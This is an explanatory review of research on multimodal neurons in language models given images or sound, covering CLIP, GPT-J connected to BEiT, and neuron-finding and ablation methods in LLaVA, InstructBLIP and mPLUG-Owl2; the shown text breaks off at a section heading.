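# Multimodal neurons beyond CLIP, in language models given images or sound

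## What a multimodal neuron is and how images enter a text-only language model

A multimodal neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to a concept, or helps produce it, in more than one kind of input or output, such as pictures and words. The idea comes from neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported in *Nature* that some human neurons fired for a particular person, in one case the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name.

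Sixteen years later Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described similar units in CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. One half of CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other half does the same for text. OpenAI trained both halves together on image-text pairs from the internet so that an image and its accompanying text would get similar vectors. Goh and colleagues studied the image half. Its unit 244, in the penultimate layer of a mid-sized version, responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, comic-book drawings of the character, and a picture of the word "spider". For contrast, they showed a unit from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographed faces but not much to drawn faces or text.

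"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" investigates what a unit responds to using the images that activated it most, artificial images generated to activate it further, and English words rendered as pictures. Because the top images alone can make a unit seem more selective than it is, the paper also samples images across the whole range of activation for a few units. For a Donald Trump unit, about 650 images were labelled by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. In a sample of 50 units from one layer, the paper judges 76% interpretable, 18% a mixture of unrelated concepts, and 6% unexplained.

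Many concepts have no unit of their own. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises by combinations of units. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, reports a failed search for a "San Francisco" unit, although CLIP often recognises photographs taken there.

In this result, "text" means letters drawn in an image, because CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, and Goh and colleagues thought abstract visual units were a natural result of this training. They found similar units in a variant trained to predict text word by word, but that variant had also learned from images and text together, so it was still unclear whether such units need joint training. Answering that would take a language model trained only on text and an image encoder trained only on images. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied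 such a pair in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* and found neurons in the language model GPT-J that turn visual input into related words.

### Neurons in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token in the input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In GPT-J, each vector is 4,096 numbers long and there are 28 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so a layer can cancel earlier content only by adding its negative.

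Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one position to another, and an MLP block, a two-layer feed-forward network that works on each position separately. In this report, "neuron" means a hidden unit of the MLP block. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons per layer, about 459,000 in total, and L14.u2019 refers to unit 2019 in layer 14. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and tokens with higher scores have a higher predicted probability of coming next.

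Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + f(x · k₃) v₃ + …

Here x is the residual-stream vector, k₁ holds the input weights of neuron 1, and v₁ holds its output weights. The product x · k₁ measures how well the vector matches the input weights. The function f (GELU, in GPT-J) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Its result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

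A made-up example shows how a neuron affects the model's choice of words. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers instead of 4,096, with x = (2, 1, 0). A neuron with input weights (1, 1, −1) then has a dot product of 3 with x. If f leaves positive numbers unchanged, the neuron's activation is also 3. Suppose also that its output weights are (0, 0.5, 1) and the vocabulary has three words.

| Word (all values invented) | Row of the unembedding matrix | Row × output weights | Change in score at activation 3 |
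|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (0, 1, 1) | 1.5 | +4.5 |
| saddle | (1, 0, 1) | 1.0 | +3.0 |
| invoice | (1, 0, −1) | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The products of row and output weights do not depend on the input. They rank the vocabulary by how much the neuron raises each word's score when it fires, and decoding a neuron means reading off the top-ranked words. The neuron's activation on a given input scales these effects. If the activation is zero, the neuron adds nothing. If it is 3, the neuron multiplies the odds of "horse" against "invoice" by e to the power 7.5, or about 1,800.

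In real models the ranking is informative but noisy. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns among the 30 top tokens of 280 randomly chosen output vectors from two language models. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens belonged to a pattern the students could name, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the other model, WikiLM, the figures were 55% and 23%. The top tokens for one GPT-2 neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". Geva and colleagues think these shares are underestimates because the students had to find patterns in lists of word pieces without context.

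Decoding also ignores the processing between the neuron and the model's output. A neuron in layer 5 may affect the output mainly by activating neurons in later layers, and its word list will not show this. Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 complicate decoding further because their neurons are gated, with two sets of input weights each instead of one. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. When it is negative, the neuron lowers the scores of the words at the top of its list.

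A decoded word list is a prediction about what a neuron does. Ablation tests that prediction directly. The experimenter sets the neuron's activation to zero, runs the model again on the same input and compares the outputs. Switching off enough neurons damages any network, so an ablation needs a control, usually an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. In the opposite intervention, called steering, the experimenter pushes activations towards a concept to see whether the model then produces it.

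### How a text-only model receives an image

GPT-J has no input for pictures, but its first layer takes vectors and does the same arithmetic on them whether or not they came from the token table. Multimodal language models rely on this. In the usual design, described in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an image encoder extracts vectors from the picture, an adapter maps them into the space of the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes them together with the prompt's tokens.

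In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) reduced the adapter to a single linear layer, a set-up they call LiMBeR. They froze the weights of a trained image encoder and a trained GPT-J, and trained only the layer between them to caption images. A linear layer can only rotate, stretch and mix the numbers in a vector. They reasoned that if this is enough to get sensible captions, the two models must already represent the world in similar ways.

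One of the encoders was BEiT, which had learned to predict hidden parts of images, without labels or captions. The system resizes the image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 196 square patches. BEiT produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch, and the linear layer turns each of these into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size GPT-J takes. These 196 vectors form the image prompt, which takes the place of 196 token vectors. The words "A picture of" follow it, and GPT-J continues the text. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes that the layer treats each vector independently, which makes the prompt long, so it takes more computation to process. Because the layer also cannot combine patches, any recognition of an object that spans several of them has to happen in BEiT or GPT-J.

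The captions were sensible, though BEiT's were the vaguest. Merullo and colleagues compared BEiT with CLIP and with NFRN50, an encoder trained to sort images into named classes. On pictures of 50 kinds of animal, the caption named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NFRN50, 13% with BEiT and 0.4% with an untrained encoder. When the captions named a wrong animal, it was on average as closely related to the right one with BEiT as with CLIP. On questions about images, given four worked examples, GPT-J answered 32% correctly with BEiT's image prompts and 37% with no image. Training BEiT further on image classification raised its main captioning score on the COCO photographs from 22.3 to 51.0. Without this extra training, BEiT seems to convey what a thing looks like but much less of what people call it.

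This makes BEiT the most informative of the three encoders for the question about joint training, because neither BEiT nor GPT-J had learned anything from the other's kind of data. The separation is not quite complete, since the linear layer (about 4.2 million weights, against GPT-J's six billion parameters) did learn from images with captions. Joint training therefore shaped the vectors that reach GPT-J's neurons, but not the neurons themselves. If a neuron fires on a horse in a photograph and favours the word "horse", it does so with weights learned from text alone.

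### Three tests for a multimodal neuron

Studies that report multimodal neurons do not all measure the same thing. The word can stand for any of three tests:

1. *Shared firing*: the neuron fires for the concept both in image input and in text input.
2. *Image to word*: the neuron fires on the concept in an image, and its output favours related words.
3. *Intervention*: changing the neuron's activation changes whether the model names the concept.

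CLIP's Spider-Man unit passes a special form of the shared-firing test, in which the text is presented as pixels. The test is stricter in a language model, because text enters as tokens and images enter through the adapter. It can also use sound instead of images. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by how much their average activation for an emotion such as "angry" stands out from that for other emotions. It does this once with recordings of angry voices and once with sentences such as "The speaker feels angry," and counts neurons near the top of both lists as shared. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) instead describes in words what activates a unit in images and what activates it in text, then measures how close the two descriptions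 are in meaning.

Schwettmann and colleagues use the image-to-word definition of a multimodal neuron. For example, unit L12.u9058 in GPT-J is most active on parts of images that contain water, and they decode its output weights into "swimming", "swim", "fishes" and "water". Goh and colleagues had earlier run a similar intervention test on CLIP. They identified the image units that contribute most to emotion words, raised the activation of the top unit for each word while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the matching word's score rose.

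A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. It would pass the image-to-word test if it fired on pictures of horses and raised the score of "horse", even if it never fired when the word appeared in the text. Another neuron might fire on both the pictures and the word, but have output weights that promote something else, or even the opposite of what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 language models and found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to reinforce the direction they detect, while those in later layers tend to remove it. A neuron that removes the direction it detects could fire whenever a horse appears and lower the score of "horse".

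Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured a similar split between what activates a sparse autoencoder feature and what the feature does to the output. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, usually spread over many neurons, which researchers find by training a second network to rebuild the activations from a few active parts. They took 100 features from every layer of two sizes of the language model Gemma 2 and scored each on how closely the tokens that activate it match the tokens it decodes to, and on how much amplifying it promotes those decoded tokens. Few features scored high on both. One in layer 8 fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect on the text, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school". The study covered features rather than single neurons, and only text, so it is at most suggestive about neurons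 in models with image input.

A neuron can also fail the intervention test because of redundancy. If forty neurons favour "horse", switching off one of them may have no visible effect. Steering a whole set of neurons can fail too. Lin and colleagues steered sets that had passed the shared-firing test and compared them with random sets of the same size. The shared neurons raised the rate of the intended answer significantly more than the random ones in only 42 of 72 combinations of model and label.

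A successful intervention also doesn't show, by itself, that a neuron has anything to do with horses. Switching off a neuron that helps GPT-J produce nouns of any kind would remove "horse" from one caption, and also "table" and "bus" from others.

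## GPT-J given images: neurons that turn visual input into words

GPT-J can caption a photograph once a linear layer connects it to BEiT. Schwettmann and colleagues wanted to know where in this process visual information becomes words. The linear layer might translate the image, giving GPT-J something equivalent to the words "horse" and "rider". Or it might only bring BEiT's vectors into a form GPT-J can process, leaving GPT-J's own layers to connect them with words. The researchers liken the set-up to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch.

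If the linear layer already turned pictures of horses into the word "horse", a seemingly multimodal neuron in GPT-J that fired on those pictures might just be responding to the word.

### Does the image prompt consist of words?

If the linear layer produced words, each vector in the image prompt should be close to the token vectors of words that describe the picture. Schwettmann and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have captioned each picture and outlined its objects. They found the five tokens nearest to each image vector and did the same for 1,000 random vectors.

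They scored the resulting words with two metrics, and higher is better on both. CLIPScore measures how close CLIP's vector for the text is to its vector for the image. BERTScore compares the text with human captions by matching each token in one to the most similar token in the other, using vectors from the language model BERT.

| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to the image prompt | 19.17 | .3291 |
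| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | .3286 |
| GPT-J's caption | 23.62 | .5251 |
| Nouns from the human captions | 27.89 | .4470 |

The image prompt and the random vectors scored almost the same. GPT-J captioned one photograph of a snowboarder "A person jumping on the ice", but the tokens nearest to one patch of it were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation happens inside GPT-J. In *ClipCap*, which connected CLIP to GPT-2, Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021) had similarly found that when they froze the language model, the vectors their adapter learned to produce had no textual meaning.

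The conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, though. Token vectors represent words before the first layer, without context. An image vector could be far from all of them and still resemble the vectors that GPT-J's middle layers produce for words in a sentence. Something the image vectors have in common may also have dominated the lookup, since "+++" is among the five nearest tokens for six of the 35 snowboarder patches listed in the supplement.

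Later studies also read image vectors by multiplying them, at a given layer, by the unembedding matrix, as if the model were about to output a word there. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), this gave object words in the late layers of LLaVA, an open multimodal model that connects CLIP to a language model. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a plate, whose patches decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from LLaVA's middle layers onward. Even at the final layer, most image vectors can't be read this way. *Revisit What You See* (2025) decoded 173,173 of them there and found that the top word named an object in the picture for only 2.03%. The unembedding matrix is also built for the last layer's output, so this method is poorly suited to testing whether early layers already hold the concept.

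Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided that problem with sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's text activations at each layer. Their model closely resembled the GPT-J one, with a linear layer connecting a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2. In early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed the image vectors poorly, and the features that fired rarely matched the picture. Both measures improved steeply and settled around layer 18 of 26, which supports the idea that translation happens inside the language model. But Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found this late convergence only in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, the image vectors never fit the text features well, although the model could still answer questions about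 images. A language model may therefore be able to use image vectors that fit its text features poorly.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to the 2023 conclusion in *LatentLens*. They ran about three million short descriptions of image regions through a language model and stored each word's vector in context at eight layers. They counted an image vector as readable if GPT-5 judged that any of the five nearest stored words related to the picture. With this method, 68% of image vectors were readable across 15 models and all layers studied, compared with 32% with the nearest-token lookup and 24% with the unembedding matrix. Most were already readable at the input, where they resembled text vectors from the middle layers (roughly 8 to 16) more than those from early layers.

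In nine of these models the language model was frozen, as GPT-J was, and three of the nine used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. The adapter was a small three-layer network, but replacing it with a linear one changed the readable share by only 0.2 percentage points in the one model where this was tested. The readable share found by nearest-token lookup varied greatly with the language model, from 34–62% with OLMo to under 20% with Qwen2. So GPT-J's result might not have carried over to another language model even in 2023.

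The 68% is a generous figure, because a word counted even if it related only loosely to the patch or to something elsewhere in the picture, and every stored phrase describes a picture. Two checks by Krojer and colleagues give a rough baseline. After 100 steps of training the adapter, when it had learned very little, about 12% of vectors counted as readable. When they trained an adapter only to answer "top" or "bottom", the share was about 38%, and the matches were generic words such as "background". The ordinary version of the same model reached 72%.

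Two more studies found early alignment in models whose language part had itself learned from images. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 3's vector for a word such as "Jupiter" and optimised an image until its vectors pointed the same way. Given a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals in images made from layer 1. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied Schwettmann and colleagues' lookup, nearly unchanged, to LLaVA and two other model families, and did find object names near the image vectors at the input. They also skipped the MLP blocks and attention at image positions altogether, and performance on most tasks hardly dropped. If GPT-J worked like that, its neurons would have little left to translate at the image patches.

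The 2023 measurement still holds on this evidence, but "translation happens inside GPT-J" is probably too strong. In later frozen models, the adapter does much of the translation by putting image vectors close to the vectors the language model computes for words in context. Krojer and colleagues tested neither GPT-J nor BEiT, and they tried the linear adapter only with CLIP, so we still don't know how much of the translation the adapter does in the original model. Either way, the image prompt does not spell out words, and GPT-J has to turn those vectors into a caption.

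### Scoring every neuron at once

To find the neurons involved, Schwettmann and colleagues let GPT-J caption a photograph and took the first noun of the caption. They then gave each neuron an attribution score for that noun:

g = Z × ∂y/∂Z

Z is the neuron's value at one image patch, before the function f (GELU) turns it into an activation. y is the noun's score when GPT-J is about to produce it. The gradient, ∂y/∂Z, is the rate at which y changes with Z. A neuron gets a high attribution score if Z is large and y is sensitive to it.

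The attribution score, Z times the slope of y at Z, estimates how much ablating the neuron would lower the noun's score. Ablation sets Z to zero, where the activation is also zero, so the actual drop is y(Z) − y(0). The estimate is exact if y changes at a constant rate between Z and zero. It is a first-order estimate because it uses only the slope at the starting point and ignores any curvature.

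Suppose a neuron fires on a patch showing a horse, and later layers carry its output to the caption so that each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the score of "horse". At Z = 3, GELU is almost a straight line, so the attribution score of 4.55 is close to the true effect: ablating the neuron would lower the score of "horse" by 4.49. At Z = 1, GELU curves more, and the attribution score is 1.62, while ablation would lower the score of "horse" by only 1.26.

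Larger errors can arise in later layers. An attention weight, which sets how much one position copies from another, cannot exceed 1. If two neurons affect the word only by pushing the same attention weight close to 1, a small change to either one has almost no effect. Both then get a score near zero, although switching off the pair could remove the word. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score "a rough heuristic". Its advantage is speed: a single backward pass through the network scores every neuron at every patch, about 90 million combinations for each image. (Later work on other models used a score that needs no gradients.)

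The noun comes from GPT-J's caption, whether or not it is correct. Schwettmann and colleagues describe the captions produced with BEiT as on par with those produced with CLIP, but Merullo and colleagues measured a captioning score of 54.9 on COCO with CLIP, more than twice the score with BEiT. Some of the neurons the method finds must therefore have contributed to an incorrect noun.

### From a photograph to a list of words

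The supplement lists the 20 highest scores for each of seven COCO photographs. In one photograph, the top neuron is L5.u13680, at patch 132, a little below the middle of the picture. The patch's image vector, plus what GPT-J's first layers had added to it, activated this neuron in layer 5. The neuron's output weights decode to a list that begins with "driver", "drivers" and "cars". Some of the other neurons for this photograph are below.

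| Neuron | Top decoded tokens | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| L5.u13680 | driver, drivers, cars | 0.0091 |
| L11.u9566 | traffic, network, networks | 0.0090 |
| L7.u6109 | automobile, automobiles, engine | 0.0078 |
| L6.u11916 | herd, loads, racing | 0.0071 |
| L7.u3273 | ride, riders, rides | 0.0062 |
| L9.u3561 | mix, CRC, critically | 0.0051 |
| L2.u14243 | ousel, Warriors, riages | 0.0048 |

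Most of the lists are about vehicles, but L6.u11916 also has "horses" among its top five tokens. L6.u11916 and L7.u3273 are also among the top neurons for another photograph, along with L14.u2019, which Schwettmann and colleagues present as a horse detector. The first two neurons seem to respond to riding and transport in general.

Schwettmann and colleagues called a neuron interpretable if at least seven of its top ten tokens were English words of three letters or more, and 50% of the top-scoring neurons passed. This is a lenient filter, since the words don't have to be related to each other or to the picture. Some of the neurons that failed also score highly on many pictures. L9.u15864, which decodes to "lihood", "/\*\*" and "Advertisements", is in the top 20 for five of the seven photographs, so what it contributes to those captions isn't a single visual concept.

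To check whether the readable lists suit their pictures, Schwettmann and colleagues decoded the top 100 neurons for each of 1,000 photographs and compared the words with the image and its human captions. As a baseline, they paired each photograph with the neurons of another. The true pairings scored higher than the shuffled ones on both CLIPScore (23.43 against 21.74) and BERTScore (.3848 against .3627), so the words do carry information about the particular picture. The neurons' CLIPScore is also close to the 23.62 of GPT-J's own captions, but that comparison favors the neurons because it uses the best-scoring neuron for each photograph, while GPT-J had only one caption.

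This is evidence that the neurons pass the image-to-word test. However, the words come entirely from decoding the weights. Schwettmann and colleagues did not test whether these neurons respond to the same concept in text, for example by giving GPT-J sentences about cars to see whether L5.u13680 fires. Decoding the weights also leaves out attention, which has to carry the neuron's contribution from an image patch to the later position where GPT-J produces the noun.

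### Where the neurons fire, and on which pictures

A neuron that detects cars should be most active on the part of the picture where the car is. To test this, Schwettmann and colleagues arranged a neuron's 196 activations in a 14-by-14 grid, enlarged the grid to the size of the image and kept only the strongest 5% of activations as a mask. They compared the mask with a human-drawn outline of the object using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). In all 12 COCO categories they tried, the top-scoring neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers.

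The match varies a lot between pictures. In the eight examples shown in the supplement, the combined mask of the top neurons scored between .13 and .68. A neuron that responded to any prominent object would also beat random neurons on this test.

Another experiment addressed the possibility that the neurons simply respond to prominent objects. Schwettmann and colleagues took ten classes from ImageNet, a labelled image collection. For each class, they scored neurons on 200 training images and kept the 20 readable neurons that came up in the most images. They then measured how active each set of 20 was on new images from all ten classes. The sets were most active on their own class, so they can't simply be responding to prominent objects. However, because the classes were chosen to be diverse and the result is an average over 20 neurons, it doesn't show that any single neuron can distinguish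 similar classes, such as horses and donkeys.

Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. This could be because GPT-J's image vectors already resembled text vectors from later layers, if they were like those Krojer and colleagues examined. Neurons in those layers learned their input weights on such text vectors. But Schwettmann and colleagues studied only one model, and the layers may be different in others.

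### Switching the neurons off

Schwettmann and colleagues switched off neurons in order of attribution score and measured the probability of the original noun. Switching off the top 6,400 reduced that probability by 80% on average, while switching off 6,400 random neurons from the same layers made little difference.

They also had GPT-J write new captions as more and more neurons were missing:

| Neurons switched off | Photograph A | Photograph B | Photograph C |
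|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave | a man and his horse |
| 50 | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man and his horse |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | a man in a kayak on a lake | the soldiers on the road |
| 200 | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake | the soldiers on the road |
| 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a man in a kayak | the soldiers |
| 6,400 | a tiger | a girl in the water | the soldiers |
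| 6,400 at random | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave | a man and his horse |

Under ablation, GPT-J's captions for photograph A stop mentioning the dog and the cat but still describe animals. The captions stay fluent, so the ablation hasn't just broken the model. The decline is uneven, since the dog and cat disappear at 100 ablated neurons but return at 200.

GPT-J does not depend on a single neuron to write "dog". The 6,400 neurons are only about 1.4% of the model's total, but still a very large group to represent one noun. Even with 50 of the most influential neurons removed, GPT-J still wrote "dog" for photograph A and "horse" for photograph C.

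The method scores neurons for the first noun of the caption, which is "man" for both of the other photographs. With 50 of these neurons switched off, the caption for photograph B still mentions a man but no longer mentions surfing. The caption for photograph C loses both the man and the horse. The neurons chosen for "man" are evidently not specific to that word, and carry much of what GPT-J takes from the whole picture.

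Switching off random neurons can't reveal this, because most of them have little influence on any caption. A stricter control would switch off the top neurons for a different noun, such as "cake", and check that GPT-J still writes "dog" for photograph A. Without that control, the ablations show that the attribution score finds neurons that affect the caption, but they don't show how many of those neurons are tied to the noun's concept.

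## LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2: finding the neurons behind a word and editing them

The attribution score measures how a neuron at an image patch affects the caption. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead searched for neurons that raise a noun's score at the position where the model is about to write it.

Pan and colleagues studied three multimodal language models. LLaVA passes 256 image vectors to a 40-layer version of Llama 2. InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 first condense the picture into fewer vectors (32 in InstructBLIP) and pass those to 32-layer models of the same family. A first version of the paper, posted in 2023, covered only LLaVA and InstructBLIP. LLaVA is less informative than GPT-J about joint training, because LLaVA's language model had learned from images.

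Each model described 1,000 photographs from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from the photo site Flickr. For every noun in these descriptions, Pan and colleagues ranked all the neurons in the language model by how much each contributed to that noun.

### The contribution score

The ranking relies on the residual stream being a sum. After the last of L layers, the vector at the last position is

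h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the token vector the model started from, and a₁ and m₁ are what the attention part and the MLP block of layer 1 added to it. If u is a word's row in the unembedding matrix, the word's score is u · h, which splits into the same terms:

score = u · e + u · a₁ + u · m₁ + … + u · a_L + u · m_L

Each MLP output is itself a sum over neurons, so a neuron with activation o and output weights v adds this much to the word's score:

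s = o × (u · v)

This is the contribution score. The activations come from one ordinary run of the model, and the products u · v come from its weights, so the method needs no gradients.

In the following made-up example, a model is about to write "church".

| Source (all values invented) | Activation | u · v for "church" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Neuron B | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
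| Neuron C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Neuron D | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Attention and token vector | | | 4.2 |
| Total score of "church" | | | 7.5 |

Neuron B is the most active, but it does little to promote "church". Neuron C barely fires, although its output weights favour "church" most. The contribution score ranks neuron A first.

The score counts only what a neuron adds directly at the last position. Suppose a neuron E detected the steeple at an image patch, and attention copied its output to the last position, where it activated neuron A. E would not appear in the table, even though A would not have fired without it. Part of E's influence is in A's activation, and part is in the attention row, which Pan and colleagues leave aside.

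They also leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before the unembedding matrix is applied. In Llama models, this step divides the whole vector by one number and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Only the multiplication can change the ranking of the neurons.

### Neurons for "church"

One of the photographs shows a church in the snow. Pan and colleagues compared the top neurons by contribution score with those from two other methods: the attribution score, taking each neuron's highest value at any patch, and a baseline that picks the neurons with the highest activation at the last position. These are the top three for LLaVA:

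| Method | Neuron | Top decoded tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution score | L31.u9192 | church, Church, churches |
| | L34.u8761 | religious, Relig, relig |
| | L39.u9669 | Church, Luther, Bishop |
| Attribution score | L24.u10906 | dex, igung, nomin |
| | L9.u4426 | comma, full stop, bird |
| | L20.u3864 | oka, backwards, рем |
| Highest activation | L39.u212 | blank, 1, hyphen |
| | L24.u5916 | arin, Kennedy, dy |
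| | L39.u5925 | blanks and dashes |

The list for L31.u9192 continues with the German words "Kirche" and "Kirchen". The attribution score worked better in mPLUG-Owl2, where its top three neurons included one for "church" and another for "snow", "ice" and "winter".

For all 1,000 photographs, Pan and colleagues measured how close the top ten tokens of the top ten neurons were to the noun. They used three measures, including BERTScore and BLEURT, a model trained to rate how similar two texts are in meaning.

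| Model | Highest activation | Attribution score | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, BERTScore | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| LLaVA, BLEURT | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.214 |
| InstructBLIP, BERTScore | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 |
| InstructBLIP, BLEURT | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.160 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, BERTScore | 0.360 | 0.620 | 0.730 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, BLEURT | 0.068 | 0.101 | 0.183 |

The contribution score ranks first in every case, but the BERTScore values are hard to interpret. In InstructBLIP, the most active neurons have a BERTScore of 0.626, even though their lists for the church photograph consist of emoticons and words such as "anyway" and "overwrite".

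The result also follows partly from how the contribution score is defined. The words at the top of a neuron's list are those with the largest u · v, and the contribution score multiplies the neuron's activation by u · v for the noun. Ranking neurons by this score therefore favours those with the noun high on their lists. The attribution score has no such term, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

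If a noun consists of several tokens, Pan and colleagues score only the first one, so the score can find neurons for a string of letters instead of a concept. The appendix has examples. When LLaVA wrote "toy", the top neuron was L39.u98, which decodes to "to" and "To". When InstructBLIP described a carnivorous plant as a "pitcher plant", the top neuron for "pitcher" was L28.u7071, whose decoded words include "pitch" and "baseball". For "flytrap", LLaVA's neurons decode to words such as "Frederick", "file" and "float". These neurons help to spell the word, and there is no reason to think they relate to plants.

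Other neurons look more conceptual. L36.u13537 in LLaVA decodes to "coast", "beach" and "ocean", and L20.u7408 to "grass", "garden" and the Chinese character for grass. (Some entries in the appendix are evidently copying errors. For mPLUG-Owl2, the same five neurons appear under "grass" and "man" with identical scores but different word lists, which is impossible because a neuron's list doesn't depend on the picture.)

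### The same neurons in different pictures

If a neuron is tied to a concept, it should rank highly for every picture of that concept. Pan and colleagues tested this with five photographs for each of twelve frequent nouns, including "dog", "beach" and "window". They found the top 100 neurons for each photograph and calculated the share that appeared in all five of a noun's lists. This share was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in the other two models. When they ranked neurons by the attribution score instead, it was mostly under 10% in LLaVA, under 30% in InstructBLIP and under 20% in mPLUG-Owl2.

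Five random sets of 100 would have practically no neurons in common, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But the five captions also share a word, and neurons that help produce the word "dog" would recur even if they had nothing to do with what dogs look like. Pan and colleagues didn't measure the overlap between photographs of different things, and their examples suggest it isn't always small. Three of LLaVA's top four neurons for "fence" in one photograph are also in the top four for "fists" in another, probably because the first token of both words is "f". L27.u2461, whose list begins with "dog" and "dogs", is the top neuron for a dog in one photograph and for a cat in another.

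In another test, they shuffled the image vectors before passing them to the language model. More of the top neurons stayed the same when ranked by contribution score than by attribution score. This stability is less impressive because the captions hardly changed either, and the test counted only nouns that appeared in both captions. For example, LLaVA described a tree with white flowers in exactly the same words after shuffling, with the same top four neurons for each of the six nouns. The test shows that the order of the vectors has little effect on these models, and that the same word tends to come from the same neurons.

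To test whether the neurons are specific, Pan and colleagues compared the top neurons' scores for related and random words. In LLaVA, the average was 3.549 for related words and 0.018 for random ones, and the gap was similarly wide in the other two models. But the "related" words came from the top of each neuron's own list. Any neuron with a positive activation scores higher for those words than for random ones, so this test can't distinguish a church neuron from any other.

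They also compared scores within single captions. In a photograph of a hotel lobby, LLaVA's top neuron for "desk" had a normalised score of 1.00 for "desk" and at most 0.01 for the other seven nouns. The scores were less distinct for an image of a man with a keyboard on his lap, where the top neuron for "lap" scored 0.25 for that word and 0.17 for "computer", perhaps because "lap" is also the start of "laptop".

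### Do these neurons respond to the picture?

The contribution score doesn't require a neuron to respond to an image. A neuron that promotes the word "church" at the last position might do the same after a sentence about a priest, with no image.

The heatmaps for LLaVA address part of this problem. Like Schwettmann and colleagues, Pan and colleagues mapped the selected neurons' activations at the image positions onto the photograph. In a picture of a man in a yellow hat, the neurons selected for "hat" were mainly active around the hat. So at least some neurons that help produce the word also fire on the object. They did not make heatmaps for the other two models because those models' image vectors do not form a square grid.

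The heatmaps are examples, though, with no overlap score and no comparison with random neurons. Most of them don't show what a single neuron does, because they average the activations of up to 1,000 neurons. In LLaVA's late layers, the vectors at image patches already decode to object words, so a late neuron that fires on the hat may be responding to something close to the word "hat" that earlier layers produced.

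The heatmaps also don't show that this activity affects the caption. What a last-layer neuron adds at an image patch can't reach the caption, because no later attention layer can copy it. For last-layer neurons such as L39.u9669, one of the three for "church", only the activation at the last position affects the caption.

### Why one method finds early neurons and the other late ones

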